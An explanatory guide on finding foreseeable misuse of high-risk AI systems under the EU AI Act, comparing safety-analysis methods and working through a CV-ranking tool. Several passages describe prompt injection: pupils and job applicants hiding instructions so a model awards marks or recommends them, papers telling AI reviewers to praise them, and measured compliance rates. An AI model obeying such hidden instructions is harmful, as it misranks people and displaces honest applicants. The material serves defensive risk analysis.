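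Car makers have a method closer to the AI problem. ISO 21448 covers harm from driver assistance systems that work as designed. An analyst lists the people who can affect the function, such as the driver and passengers. For each person, they ask what happens if that person misunderstands the system, misjudges the situation, makes a slip, misuses the system on purpose or is unable to act. They then combine the answer with a traffic situation. For example, a driver might believe that lane keeping also brakes for pedestrians and read a message while passing a school.

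The standard distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse triggers the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a city street. Indirect misuse leaves the person less able to cope when the system goes wrong, as when a driver reads a message at the wheel. A teacher who uses a tool built for history essays to mark physics scripts is misusing it directly. Copying the tool's marks without checking them is indirect misuse, because the tool would have made the same mistakes anyway and the teacher has only removed the check on them. This suggests that a provider can reduce the risk from indirect misuse either by getting teachers to check more or by reducing the tool's mistakes.

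ISO 21448 also excludes "feature abuse", the intentional alteration of how the system operates. Under the AI Act, a provider would still have to ask whether the alteration was easy enough to predict.

### Methods that start from the system

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began with military hardware in the 1940s, and engineers now apply it to almost everything. The analyst lists the parts of a product or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail, why, and with what effect. Each failure then gets three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*). The product of the three is the risk priority number:

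*RPN* = *S* × *O* × *D*

For the exam tool, the step might be that a teacher reads the script, the failure that the teacher skips it, and the effect that a wrong mark stands. If the scores are 8, 6 and 7, the number is their product, 336.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) multiplies scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and the product looks more exact than it is. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 5 gets 100, and so does one with scores of 2, 10 and 5, although the first is severe but rare and the second is minor but frequent. Most users of the method know this and look at severity separately. Gaps in the list of failures are harder to fix. *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009) compared the results of two hospital teams in London that analysed the same process for giving two antibiotics, and only about 17% of the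 failures appeared on both lists. A single FMEA therefore finds only some of the possible failures, and a provider shouldn't treat its list as complete.

FMEA also takes failures one at a time, so it tends to miss trouble that arises when every part does its job.

Guide words come from the chemical industry, where the method is called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The team picks one flow in the system and states what is supposed to happen. It then applies a fixed set of words to that intention, typically *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*, plus a few for timing, such as *early* and *late*. For each deviation that makes sense, the team looks for a cause and a consequence. For example, suppose the flow is "the proposed mark goes to the teacher". Under *as well as*, the mark also goes straight to the school's records software, and under *other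 than*, the head teacher uses the marks to decide promotions.

The behaviour prompts miss misuses like these two, which fit the half of the legal definition that deals with "interaction with other systems". But the method is tedious. With 20 flows and 11 guide words, the team has 220 questions to answer, many of them silly, and bored people tend to answer quickly.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

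1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what. The head teacher sets deadlines for the teacher, the teacher approves marks in the tool, and the tool sends them to the register.
3. For each control action, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out why a controller might do that.

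In step 3, "approve the mark" is unsafe if the teacher has not read the script. Step 4 is to work out what the teacher believed at the time. Perhaps the first fifty marks were all sensible, so the teacher concluded that the tool was reliable. Nothing has failed here, and the tool's good performance helped cause the unsafe approval. The drawing also includes the head teacher's deadline, which a task analysis of the teacher's screen would probably leave out.

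For these reasons, STPA has enthusiastic supporters among AI safety researchers, and it seems a good fit. The comparative evidence is more modest. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman et al., 2019) applied both methods to a car collision avoidance system and found nearly the same types of hazard with each. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani et al., 2023) applied both to an image generator for artists and found social and ethical hazards with each, although neither method was designed to look for them.

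### Starting from bad intentions

Software designers often describe a system through use cases, which are short accounts of what a user wants and how the system responds. Security engineers added the misuse case, an account of what somebody *shouldn't* be able to do. Sindre and Opdahl (2005), in *Eliciting Security Requirements with Misuse Cases*, described a process that comes down to this:

1. Decide what needs protecting.
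2. Ask who might want to damage or exploit it, and write a misuse case for each of them.
3. Draw a line from each misuse case to the use case it threatens.
4. Judge the risk, then add requirements that would prevent or detect the misuse.

For the exam tool, one misuse case is a pupil who hides an instruction in the exam script to get full marks. This threatens the use case "mark a script", and adding a function that strips out hidden text would reduce the threat. The teacher who favours some pupils also gets a misuse case, because an insider with a valid password can be as much of a problem.

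Drawing the attackers first may not be the best way to find threats. Opdahl and Sindre later compared misuse cases, their own method, with attack trees, in which the analyst starts from an attacker's goal and branches out into ways of reaching it. In two experiments, 63 students in total found more threats with attack trees. This result may not hold for practising analysts, and neither technique helps find misuse by people who aren't attacking the system, such as tired teachers.

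### What happens outside the meeting room

A team can use all of these methods without leaving its office. The results then depend on what the team can imagine, and some misuse is hard to imagine or easy to dismiss.

Searching incident records takes little effort and can reveal misuses that a provider overlooked or thought unlikely. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor collect reports about AI systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a large public database of problems with medical devices. The analyst searches for products with a similar purpose, works out what the user did in each case, and asks whether someone could do the same with the new product. The search should extend beyond the product's own market. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them. After reading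 that story, a designer of exam software could no longer call it far-fetched that a pupil would hide similar instructions in an answer, even if no school had ever reported it.

Records of this kind are strongly biased towards newsworthy cases. Journalists won't write about a teacher who accepts ninety marks from an AI system without question, for example. Analysts also can't use these records to calculate how often misuse occurs, because nobody knows the total number of uses.

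Complaints about similar products pick up smaller troubles. Useful places to look include reviews, support forums, exam appeals and, where a competitor's customers will talk, the customers. They often reveal workarounds, such as one login that a whole department shares. But people complain about what they notice, and a pupil who doesn't know that software proposed the mark won't complain about the software. (A provider's own data from use after release is another matter, and is no help before the first release.)

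Usability tests show what people do rather than what a team thinks they will do. The provider recruits people from each group of users, gives them realistic tasks without coaching, watches them work, and asks them afterwards to explain their choices. For the exam tool, the testers could plant a few badly wrong marks and count how many the teachers catch.

How much such a test can find is a matter of arithmetic. If a share *p* of users would commit a certain misuse during the session, the chance that at least one of *n* participants does so is

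1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

FDA guidance from 2016 recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users in the final test of a medical device. With 15 teachers, the chances are:

| Share of teachers who would do it | Chance of seeing it at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 500 | 3% |

The company would need about 1,500 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing the one teacher in five hundred who misuses the system this way. Usability tests are therefore very good for finding common misuse but close to useless for rare misuse, which the company has to think of itself or find in incident records.

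The formula also assumes that people behave in the test as they do at work, which is a bigger worry. A teacher who marks ten scripts while a researcher takes notes will probably read all ten. The company would learn more by giving the teacher ninety scripts and a deadline, but even then hardly anyone would favour a pupil while being watched.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers choose a goal, such as an undeserved high mark, and try everything they can think of to achieve it within agreed limits. They record which attempts work and how much skill and time each one took, then repeat the attempts after every fix. This testing is hard to replace for AI systems because nobody can tell from the design documents whether a model will follow an instruction in tiny letters at the foot of a page. It might ignore "award full marks" but follow a polite note made to look as if it came from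 the exam board. The record of time and skill helps the provider judge how foreseeable each trick is, although the tests can't show how many pupils would want to try it.

### Asking a language model

Language models can list possible misuses in seconds, and researchers began building tools to do this in about 2023. The early tools are mainly of historical interest because their models were far weaker than those on sale in December 2026, but experiments with them revealed a problem that persists.

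Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, combined a list of people whom a system might affect with a list of ways in which AI systems go wrong. Each combination became a short story with the harm left blank for crowd workers or a language model to fill in. This produced 4,113 possible harms for five planned systems. The people and the model together gave more varied answers than either did alone. In interviews, nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results and found harms and affected groups that they believed they would otherwise have missed. They also said that the tool could lead users to review ideas instead of coming up with their own.

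*Farsight* (Wang et al., 2024) moved the suggestions into the software where people were writing prompts for new applications. The tool showed news of related incidents alongside editable, model-generated lists of uses, affected people and harms. In a study with 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at spotting harms without help after using the tool. This result is more interesting than a long list of harms because it suggests that the tool taught them something.

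Two publications from 2025 describe more structured methods. In *RiskRAG*, Rao and colleagues had a model draft risk reports from 450,000 model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models, and from about 600 real incidents. In one study, 50 developers preferred these reports to ordinary model cards. In a second, with 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, the reports led to more careful choices of a model for a given job. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi and colleagues tested ChatGPT on STPA for an emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. The model was unreliable when it worked alone, but it could outperform human experts with a carefully designed division of labour. The experiments date from 2023, so the finding about the model working alone may well be out of date.

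Models can also do some of the adversarial testing. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng et al., 2025) had a model write attacks in the character of either a security expert or an ordinary user, which raised the attacks' success rate by up to 144% over an existing automated method. The ordinary-user character is the valuable one for a provider that has to predict how ordinary users will behave.

These experiments measured variety, preference, learning or success against a model, which are reasonable measures, but none tested whether the suggested misuses later happened. AHA! and RiskRAG also focus more on what the AI system does wrong than on what its users do. An exam company would therefore have to ask the model how a tired, ambitious or biased teacher might behave.

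The problem that the nine professionals noticed has worsened as models have become cheaper. If the company asks for 1,000 misuses and spends three minutes on each, it will spend 50 hours reading, mostly about trivial or repeated cases. If nobody reads the list, the company has a written record of misuses it ignored, which is worse than having no list.

### Choosing between the methods

Little evidence shows which method finds the most misuse per euro. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of assessing AI risk and finds that many remain theoretical or tied to one field, without thorough testing across different organisations. The comparison below is therefore based partly on how the methods work, and the costs are rough guesses for a product the size of the exam tool.

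| Method | Finds | Tends to miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour prompts | Common shortcuts and slips | Deliberate misuse, links between systems | An afternoon |
| Task analysis and use-error categories | Errors at particular steps, and their causes | Deliberate misuse, pressure from management | Several days |
| FMEA | Single failures and their effects | Trouble when every part works | Several days |
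| Guide words | Odd data flows and repurposed output | Motives | Several days of a whole team's time |
| STPA | Misplaced trust, deadlines, interactions | Little in principle, but depends heavily on the drawing | One to several weeks, plus training |
| Vehicle misuse scenarios | Misunderstood limits, lapsed supervision | Deliberate alteration of the system | Several days |
| Misuse cases | Cheating and sabotage | Honest mistakes | One or two days |
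| Incidents and complaints | Misuse that nobody in the team imagined | Quiet misuse, anything new | A few days |
| Usability tests | What people do, and why | Rare or shameful behaviour | Weeks, plus participants |
| Adversarial testing | Which tricks work, and how easily | How many people would try them | Days to weeks, repeated after changes |
| Language model suggestions | A wide range of ideas | Which ideas are realistic | Minutes to generate, days to review |

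A small company could reasonably start with the behaviour prompts, one or two misuse cases and a search of incident records, which together take about a week. If it can then afford only one expensive method, a usability test under real time pressure is probably the best choice for the exam tool, because the tool's most likely misuse is a common one. A system that passes its output to other software with no person in between may have no user to observe, so the money would be better spent on guide words or STPA.

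## What does the analysis look like for one system?

Recruitment suits a full worked example better than exam marking does, because researchers have run experiments on how people use AI advice in hiring. Suppose a provider sells employers a tool that reads job applications, gives each one a score from 0 to 100 and lists them from the best match to the worst. The provider means it only to help a recruiter decide. (The tool and its customers are invented.)

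The tool is plainly high-risk. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, quote the relevant entry in Annex III, which covers systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The provider begins by writing down what the tool is for, since nobody can identify a misuse without that:

| Item | Provider's statement |
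| --- | --- |
| Intended purpose | To propose the order in which a recruiter reads the applications for one advertised job. The recruiter reads all of them and decides whom to invite |
| Users | Recruiters and hiring managers |
| Affected people | Applicants, including those with career breaks, disabilities or foreign qualifications |
| Tested limits | Typed CVs in Dutch or English, for office jobs with 50 to 500 applications |

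The most important words are "reads all of them". If the provider had written only that the tool "supports recruitment decisions", a recruiter who rejected forty applicants without reading their applications could claim that the tool had supported the decision.

At least one real product has much the same purpose. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a CV sorter in use at AcademicTransfer, a Dutch academic jobs platform where some of them work. The sorter suggests a reading order and filters nobody out. In a test on 300 CVs written by a language model, a committee that followed this order would reach 95% of the relevant candidates after reading about half the CVs. That figure is a good selling point, but it also gives committees that know it a reason to stop reading halfway, which is a foreseeable misuse.

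The same audit shows how calling a system "tested" can mislead. The language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates, so sorting by length alone put all the best ones at the top. Mohammadi and colleagues generated a second set of CVs of similar length, and the main result held. But half of the test CVs were relevant, and the share may be far lower in a real pile, so the provider can't promise every customer the same saving.

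### Six possible misuses

Each candidate has to pass both parts of the legal definition: it must fall outside the intended purpose, and it must be foreseeable.

The first possible misuse is the automatic cut-off. An employer with 400 applications for one job tells its recruiters to reject everyone who scores below 60. This meets the definition because nobody reads the rejected applications, and because an employer with a large pile of scored CVs is likely to do this. The same score can also mean different things in different models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four language models judge 210 CVs for 14 jobs, and looked for the cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. If the provider replaces the model inside its tool, a cut-off of 60 can become much stricter or looser even if no customer changes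 it.

A recruiter may also accept the ranking without reading the applications, for example by inviting the top ten and never opening the rest. This meets the definition for the same reasons, although it involves no rule or threshold. It should have its own entry because the remedy may differ. The employer usually decides on a cut-off, whereas leaving applications unread may be one recruiter's habit when busy.

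Using the tool for promotions or dismissals is clearly outside its purpose, which covers advertised jobs, though an employee who applies for an advertised job is an ordinary applicant. This misuse seems foreseeable where the employer keeps staff CVs in the same software, since a manager who has to cut ten posts could rank forty colleagues in a minute. The provider should record that it included this misuse based on ease and motive rather than on observed examples.

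An employer that recruits in Brussels will eventually upload CVs in French, which the provider never tested. The tool will probably produce a score anyway, and the recruiter will have no way to tell that it is less reliable than the others. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes an extreme example from a test of a different kind of hiring tool, in which a candidate who spoke only German received a high score for English. Uploading French CVs meets the definition of foreseeable misuse as long as the provider has stated the tool's language limits. If the provider advertises the tool as "for all of Europe" on its sales page, French CVs are part of the intended purpose, and the problem is inadequate testing rather than misuse. Punzi and colleagues drew up compliance questions with an Italian bank, including which languages a tool supports and how the provider checked any translation.

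The arguable case is an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, such as a line in white type telling the model to recommend them. Like a pupil's hidden note in an exam script, this could be an attack, misuse or both. The recruiter is using the tool as the provider intended, which suggests it is not misuse. But the Act's definition does not specify whose behaviour must be foreseeable, and a tool that follows hidden instructions is no longer ranking people by their qualifications. Counting the trick as misuse seems slightly better, though the provider would gain little by disputing this, because the trick would otherwise be a foreseeable risk of intended use, which Article 9 also covers.

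Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 press report of applicants hiding instructions to the model in their CVs. In their tests, separating the CV text from the model's own instructions cut compliance with embedded requests from about 96% to below 6%. That is a large improvement, but at a 6% rate, six of every hundred applicants who cheat this way would still succeed, and each may take an honest applicant's place.

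In the last misuse, an employer's software agent collects the scores every evening and sends out invitations and rejections with no recruiter involved. This meets the definition of foreseeable misuse if the provider sells a way for other software to connect to the system, because the interaction is then foreseeable.

The list of six is not complete. For example, if recruiters can type requests to the tool, one may ask it to waive a requirement for a friend. Roy and colleagues also tested this and found that clear rules about who may ask for what cut compliance with unauthorised requests from about 65% to 1%.

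### What people do with a recommendation

The best evidence for the cut-off comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to the law firm Keystone Law (2026). The ICO concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). A provider therefore can't find this misuse just by asking customers whether a human decides.

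Experiments provide more evidence about the unread ranking. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington study, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good CVs, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so that they could control the level of bias.

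Without recommendations, participants hiring for well-paid jobs chose a mostly white group 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Milder bias, modelled on real systems, moved the figure to 75% or 25%, depending on which group the AI favoured. In these milder cases, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

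The results cover 1,526 rounds, but they don't show that people stop reading. Because the four main candidates were equally good, following the AI didn't lower the quality of the choice and may have been a way to break a tie. The participants were members of an online panel, and most had little or no hiring experience. The researchers excluded 345 of the original 2,300 rounds, in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended.

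Professionals behaved differently in a European Commission experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy and showed each 12 pairs of applicants. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI, and some had one that took gender and nationality into account. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance, although they would have earned more by following the AI.

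So it would be wrong to write in a risk file that recruiters always do what the AI recommends. But the discriminatory AI still shifted choices against women and Italians. Participants followed it as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This suggests that a warning may not be enough to solve the problem.

Reliance probably also varies from vacancy to vacancy. The recruiters in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) decided for each vacancy whether to look at the AI's recommendations, often based on the sector and how difficult the job seemed. An average across all vacancies would hide this variation.

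### Estimating one risk

None of this evidence supplies the share of customers who will use a cut-off, so the provider has to begin with assumptions. All of the following figures are invented. The provider has 20 customers, and each receives 1,000 suitable applicants a year. Of the customers, 30% reject by cut-off, and 4% of suitable applicants fall below it. The number of wrongful rejections a year is then

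20 × 1,000 × 30% × 4% = 240

If a control reduces the share of customers using a cut-off from 30% to 10%, the result falls to 80.

Both percentages could easily be wrong. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, which would give 168 wrongful rejections. The ICO's findings suggest that companies underreport this, so the true share may be much higher. As a rough comparison for the share of suitable applicants missed, Mohammadi and colleagues ran simulations in which the tool learned from randomly chosen CVs and missed 3 to 4% of the relevant ones. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) simulated 1,000 pairs of CVs and jobs and reports a miss rate of 8% for software that compares meanings and 55% for software that matches keywords.

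| Suitable applicants missed | 10% of customers use a cut-off | 30% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| 4% | 80 | 240 | 480 |
| 8% | 160 | 480 | 960 |
| 55% | 1,100 | 3,300 | 6,600 |

Even without the keyword row, the results range from 20 to 960, so 240 is at best a rough guide to scale. The calculation is more useful for comparing controls. Cutting the share of customers from 30% to 10% removes two thirds of the wrongful rejections in every row, whatever the miss rate.

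The total also doesn't show who is rejected. Six of the 20 customers use a cut-off, and each wrongly rejects 40 people. These could be 240 different people, or the same 40 if they apply to all six employers and the tool marks them down each time. The second possibility is plausible. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines data from the assessment vendor pymetrics and finds that applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to more often than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Similarly, an average miss rate of 4% could mean 3% for 90% of applicants and 13% for the other 10%, perhaps those with career breaks. The provider should calculate the rate separately for each of the groups it named at the start.

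The severity of each rejection depends on whether the applicant would otherwise have got the job, and most suitable applicants would not have. If one in twenty would have, about 12 of the 240 rejected applicants lose a job and the rest lose a fair chance at one. Recruiters who read every CV would overlook some good candidates too, so some of the 240 rejections would happen without the tool.

### Choosing controls in order

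The provider considers controls in the legal order set out in paragraph 5 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page: design, then safeguards, then information and training. The obvious design change for the cut-off is to remove the number, but recruiters need some explanation of the ranking to question it, which is why AcademicTransfer's sorter shows a score. A reasonable compromise is to show the score and the reasons for it only after the recruiter opens the application, leave scores out of exported files, and allow rejection only from inside an opened application. Some risk remains, because an employer can still open each CV below fiftieth place and reject it without reading it.

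As a partial safeguard, the tool could randomly pick ten of the applications that the recruiter closed within seconds and send them to a second person to read before the rejection letters go out. If an employer has rejected 200 people in this way for one vacancy and eight of them were suitable, a sample of ten has about a one in three chance of including at least one of the eight. Over ten such vacancies, the chance is above 98%. The check is therefore much more likely to reveal an employer's habit of hasty rejection than to prevent a particular applicant from being wrongly rejected.

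The provider then writes the instructions, which under *Recital 65* should include any foreseeable circumstances of misuse that may lead to risks. It therefore can't omit the cut-off for fear of encouraging customers to use it. It should also state the measured miss rate, because customers are less likely to ignore "4 in 100 suitable applicants fall below this line" than "use with care".

There is some evidence for training, but it is weaker than the publicity suggests. According to University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias dropped by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. In the paper itself, this drop is only a trend, and no individual comparison was statistically significant. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers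 data on their own performance and possible biases. That would be easy here, since the tool can record how long each application stays open.

### Testing the design change

The fall from 30% to 10% is still a guess. Article 9 does not clearly require a test under misuse, but the provider has no other good way to support the figure before release. It could proceed as follows:

1. Give 100 working recruiters 120 applications each, a deadline, and a note from a fictional manager suggesting that they drop the bottom half.
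2. Plant ten suitable applicants in that bottom half.
3. Count everyone who rejects most of the bottom half after less than ten seconds per application.
4. Pass the design if no more than four of the 100 recruiters do this.

The limit is four because a true share of 10% would produce a result of four or fewer only about 2% of the time. A limit of ten would be too high because a design with a true share of 13% would often pass. The provider must set the limit before the test, as Article 9(8) requires for testing in general.

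Two comparison groups would make the result much more informative. One would use the old screen with visible scores, and the other would read the applications in random order without AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends a human-only group for such experiments. It also treats having a human in the loop as weak evidence unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. The planted applicants show whether the recruiters in the test could correct it.

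The test includes a manager's note because the calculation counts customers, not the individuals being tested, and even a conscientious recruiter may follow a company rule. The note simulates that pressure, but only records from real customers will show how many employers set such a rule.

### The finished entry

The provider can now write the entry for its risk management file. The entry needs a limit for acceptable risk, and a rate works better than a total because a total grows with every new customer even if the tool stays the same. The estimate of 240 is 1.2% of all suitable applicants, and 80 is 0.4%. The limits below are invented, like the other figures.

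| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Misuse | An employer rejects everyone below a score or rank, and nobody reads their applications |
| Legal definition | Met. The stated purpose is that a recruiter reads every application, and the ICO found similar behaviour among employers |
| Hazard | A low score for a suitable applicant |
| Hazardous situation | The employer relies on that score alone |
| Harm | A lost chance of a job, and possible discrimination. The applicant will rarely find out why |
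| Risk before controls | 240 a year, or 1.2% of suitable applicants. Range 60 to 960 |
| Design | Score visible only in an opened application, no scores in exports, no bulk rejection |
| Safeguard | A second person reads ten randomly chosen quick rejections before letters go out |
| Information and training | Instructions state the miss rate and warn against cut-offs. Recruiters see their own reading times |
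| Test | 100 recruiters under time pressure. Pass if no more than four use a cut-off |
| Residual risk | 80 a year, or 0.4%. Range 20 to 160, if the control works as assumed |
| Limit | 0.5% of suitable applicants overall, and 1% in any group named in the purpose statement |
| Decision | Not yet acceptable. Release only if the test succeeds, the measured miss rate is at most 5%, and no group exceeds its limit |
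| Review | After any change of model or language, or when a customer's records show a sharp line between read and unread applications |

The decision uses a 5% threshold because, if 10% of customers use a cut-off, a miss rate above 5% pushes the total over the 0.5% limit. At the 8% miss rate from the simulation, the tool would exceed that limit. The provider should therefore next spend money on measuring its own miss rate more accurately, using real applications if the law and the applicants allow it.

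## Who should carry out the analysis?

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for the misuse analysis but leaves it almost free to choose who does the work. The company that sells the hiring tool could give the job to its engineers, its lawyers or a consultant. If a consultant overlooks the automatic cut-off, the company still has to answer to the authority, although its contract with the consultant may let it recover some of the cost.

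### What the rules ask for

Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning a documented set of policies and procedures for complying with the Act. This must include the risk management system from Article 9 and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The provider therefore has to document who is responsible for the misuse analysis. Article 17 doesn't require a particular profession for this role. A small provider may use simpler arrangements if they still give the protection the Act requires.

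*Recital 65* adds that providers should involve "experts and external stakeholders" when relevant. But this advice concerns the choice of risk controls, and the next sentence, on identifying misuse, doesn't repeat it. A provider could follow the wording by identifying misuses without outside help and consulting outsiders only about the controls. Yet outsiders seem more useful for identifying misuse. A recruiter, for example, can tell the provider that colleagues never open applications ranked below fiftieth, which is more useful than the recruiter's opinion on how to redesign the screen.

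The medical device standard ISO 14971 is more specific and requires top management to provide enough resources, assign competent people, set the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and review the process at planned intervals. These people must have suitable education, training, skills and experience. Where appropriate, they must also know the device, its technology, how people use it, and risk management techniques. The manufacturer has to keep records of their competence. Hardly anyone knows all of this, so a manufacturer normally uses a team whose members have the required knowledge between them.

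The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC has clauses with the same two titles, "Management responsibilities" and "Competence of personnel". The first covers running and reviewing the process, and the policy behind the criteria for acceptable risk. The draft defines top management as whoever directs and controls the provider at the highest level, so the hiring company's directors probably can't leave that policy to the product team. The competence clause is less than a page long and probably follows ISO 14971 closely. If so, providers will have to show that their analysts are competent, but also work out for themselves which professions they need.

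### What engineers notice

Engineers are the obvious choice to lead the analysis. They know what the tool can do and can often tell within minutes whether a misuse is technically possible. Article 9 also puts design changes first, and engineers have to make those changes. However, they may overlook some risks.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of AI agents they were building. The developers were most alert to risks close to the product, such as inaccurate output (19 of the 35) and actions that nobody could explain or trace (16). They paid less attention to more distant effects, such as job losses. Fifteen described having limited responsibility for risks in other teams' components or outside their own role. One suggested that if the tool doesn't work well, "the office worker is to blame". That developer would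 be a poor choice to lead a misuse analysis, in which the provider takes responsibility for addressing users' predictable mistakes. Another took nearly the opposite view, and all 35 worked for one company, so the attitude may not be typical.

A much larger comparison also suggests that developers concentrate on the technology. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 37,401 mentions of risk from model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 recorded incidents:

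| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

For the hiring tool, the last row matters most, because the automatic cut-off and the unread ranking are both forms of overreliance. (The 2% among incidents is weak evidence that overreliance is rare, given the bias of incident records towards newsworthy cases.)

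The developers' column probably understates what developers could foresee if asked. On the model cards, 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, and many were unfilled templates. The publisher of a general language model also can't know that a customer will use it to rank job applicants, whereas the hiring company's engineers know what their tool is for.

Some people don't look for unintended consequences. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities for *That's important, but*. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of research, but none did so proactively, even though 18 had already experienced such consequences from their own work. Some relied on their university's ethics board, which in the United States is not allowed to review effects on society at large. Doctoral students relied on their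 supervisors to spot problems, while several professors believed that ethics courses had prepared the students.

The researchers were academics with no legal duty to predict misuse, so commercial engineers working under the Act may do better. The researchers did think about consequences when a grant application or conference required a statement about them, which suggests that a duty helps. However, they considered such statements superficial. The analysis needs engineers, but they are probably not the best people to lead the search for misuses.

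### People who know the work

Domain experts, such as former recruiters, know the deadlines and habits that lead to misuse. In *Active Involvement of End-Users in an EHR Procurement Process*, health-care staff tried out electronic record systems before a purchase and found 258 of the 265 usability problems, and usability experts added the other seven. The study tested whether staff could do this at all, so it was not a fair comparison of the two groups. People also notice an awkward screen more easily than their own bad habits, so a recruiter who has rejected people by cut-off for ten years may not think of it as misuse.

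Deployers know their own practice best, so the provider of the hiring system should talk to its customers. But customers are less suited to leading the analysis, because an employer that uses a cut-off has a reason not to disclose it, and each employer sees only its own recruiters. The first analysis also has to be ready before release, when the provider may have no customers.

Human factors specialists study how people use equipment and where they go wrong. They are trained to watch people work, which is a good way to discover habits that recruiters no longer notice in themselves. They seem the best choice to lead the analysis of the hiring tool, because its most likely misuses come from hurry and misplaced trust. They would be a weaker choice for a product that mainly exchanges data with other software, and few start-ups employ them.

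Lawyers can check whether each entry meets the legal definition and explain which kinds of discrimination are unlawful. But once a misuse is on the list, the company can no longer call it unforeseeable, so a cautious lawyer leading the analysis may prefer a short, vague list when the engineers need a long, specific one. It seems sensible to let lawyers correct the entries but not decide how many there are.

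### Affected people and outside testers

Job applicants bear most of the harm from the hiring tool, so there is good reason to ask them about it. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the United States to choose a use for a powerful AI system and describe the harm that misuse could cause. About 35% mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation, and 33% mentioned economic harm. Nearly 10% mentioned overreliance, but this figure isn't comparable with the developers' 0.6%, which is a share of mentions rather than people. About 6% mentioned distrust of institutions, one of the concerns that Mun and colleagues think complement experts' lists.

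The answers describe consequences more than behaviour. For example, a participant who writes that people could lose their income has not told the provider what a recruiter will do with 400 applications. The participants also chose their own uses for an imaginary technology, so they might be more specific about a real product.

Affected people also see only part of a system. An applicant who receives a rejection letter, for example, cannot see the cut-off behind it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States scenarios about a fictional chatbot. The participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that begin with developers' decisions, such as how to collect data. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) similarly found that users' own reports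 about chatbots mostly concerned basic performance failures.

Applicants are therefore better placed to describe harms, and perhaps the tricks that other applicants use, than to lead the whole analysis. Taking part can also be unpleasant. In the experiment described in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people tried to make a language model produce stereotypes about their own group. They valued what they learned about AI but found the work emotionally hard. A company that wants rejected applicants to test its tool for discrimination should warn them about what they may see and let them stop.

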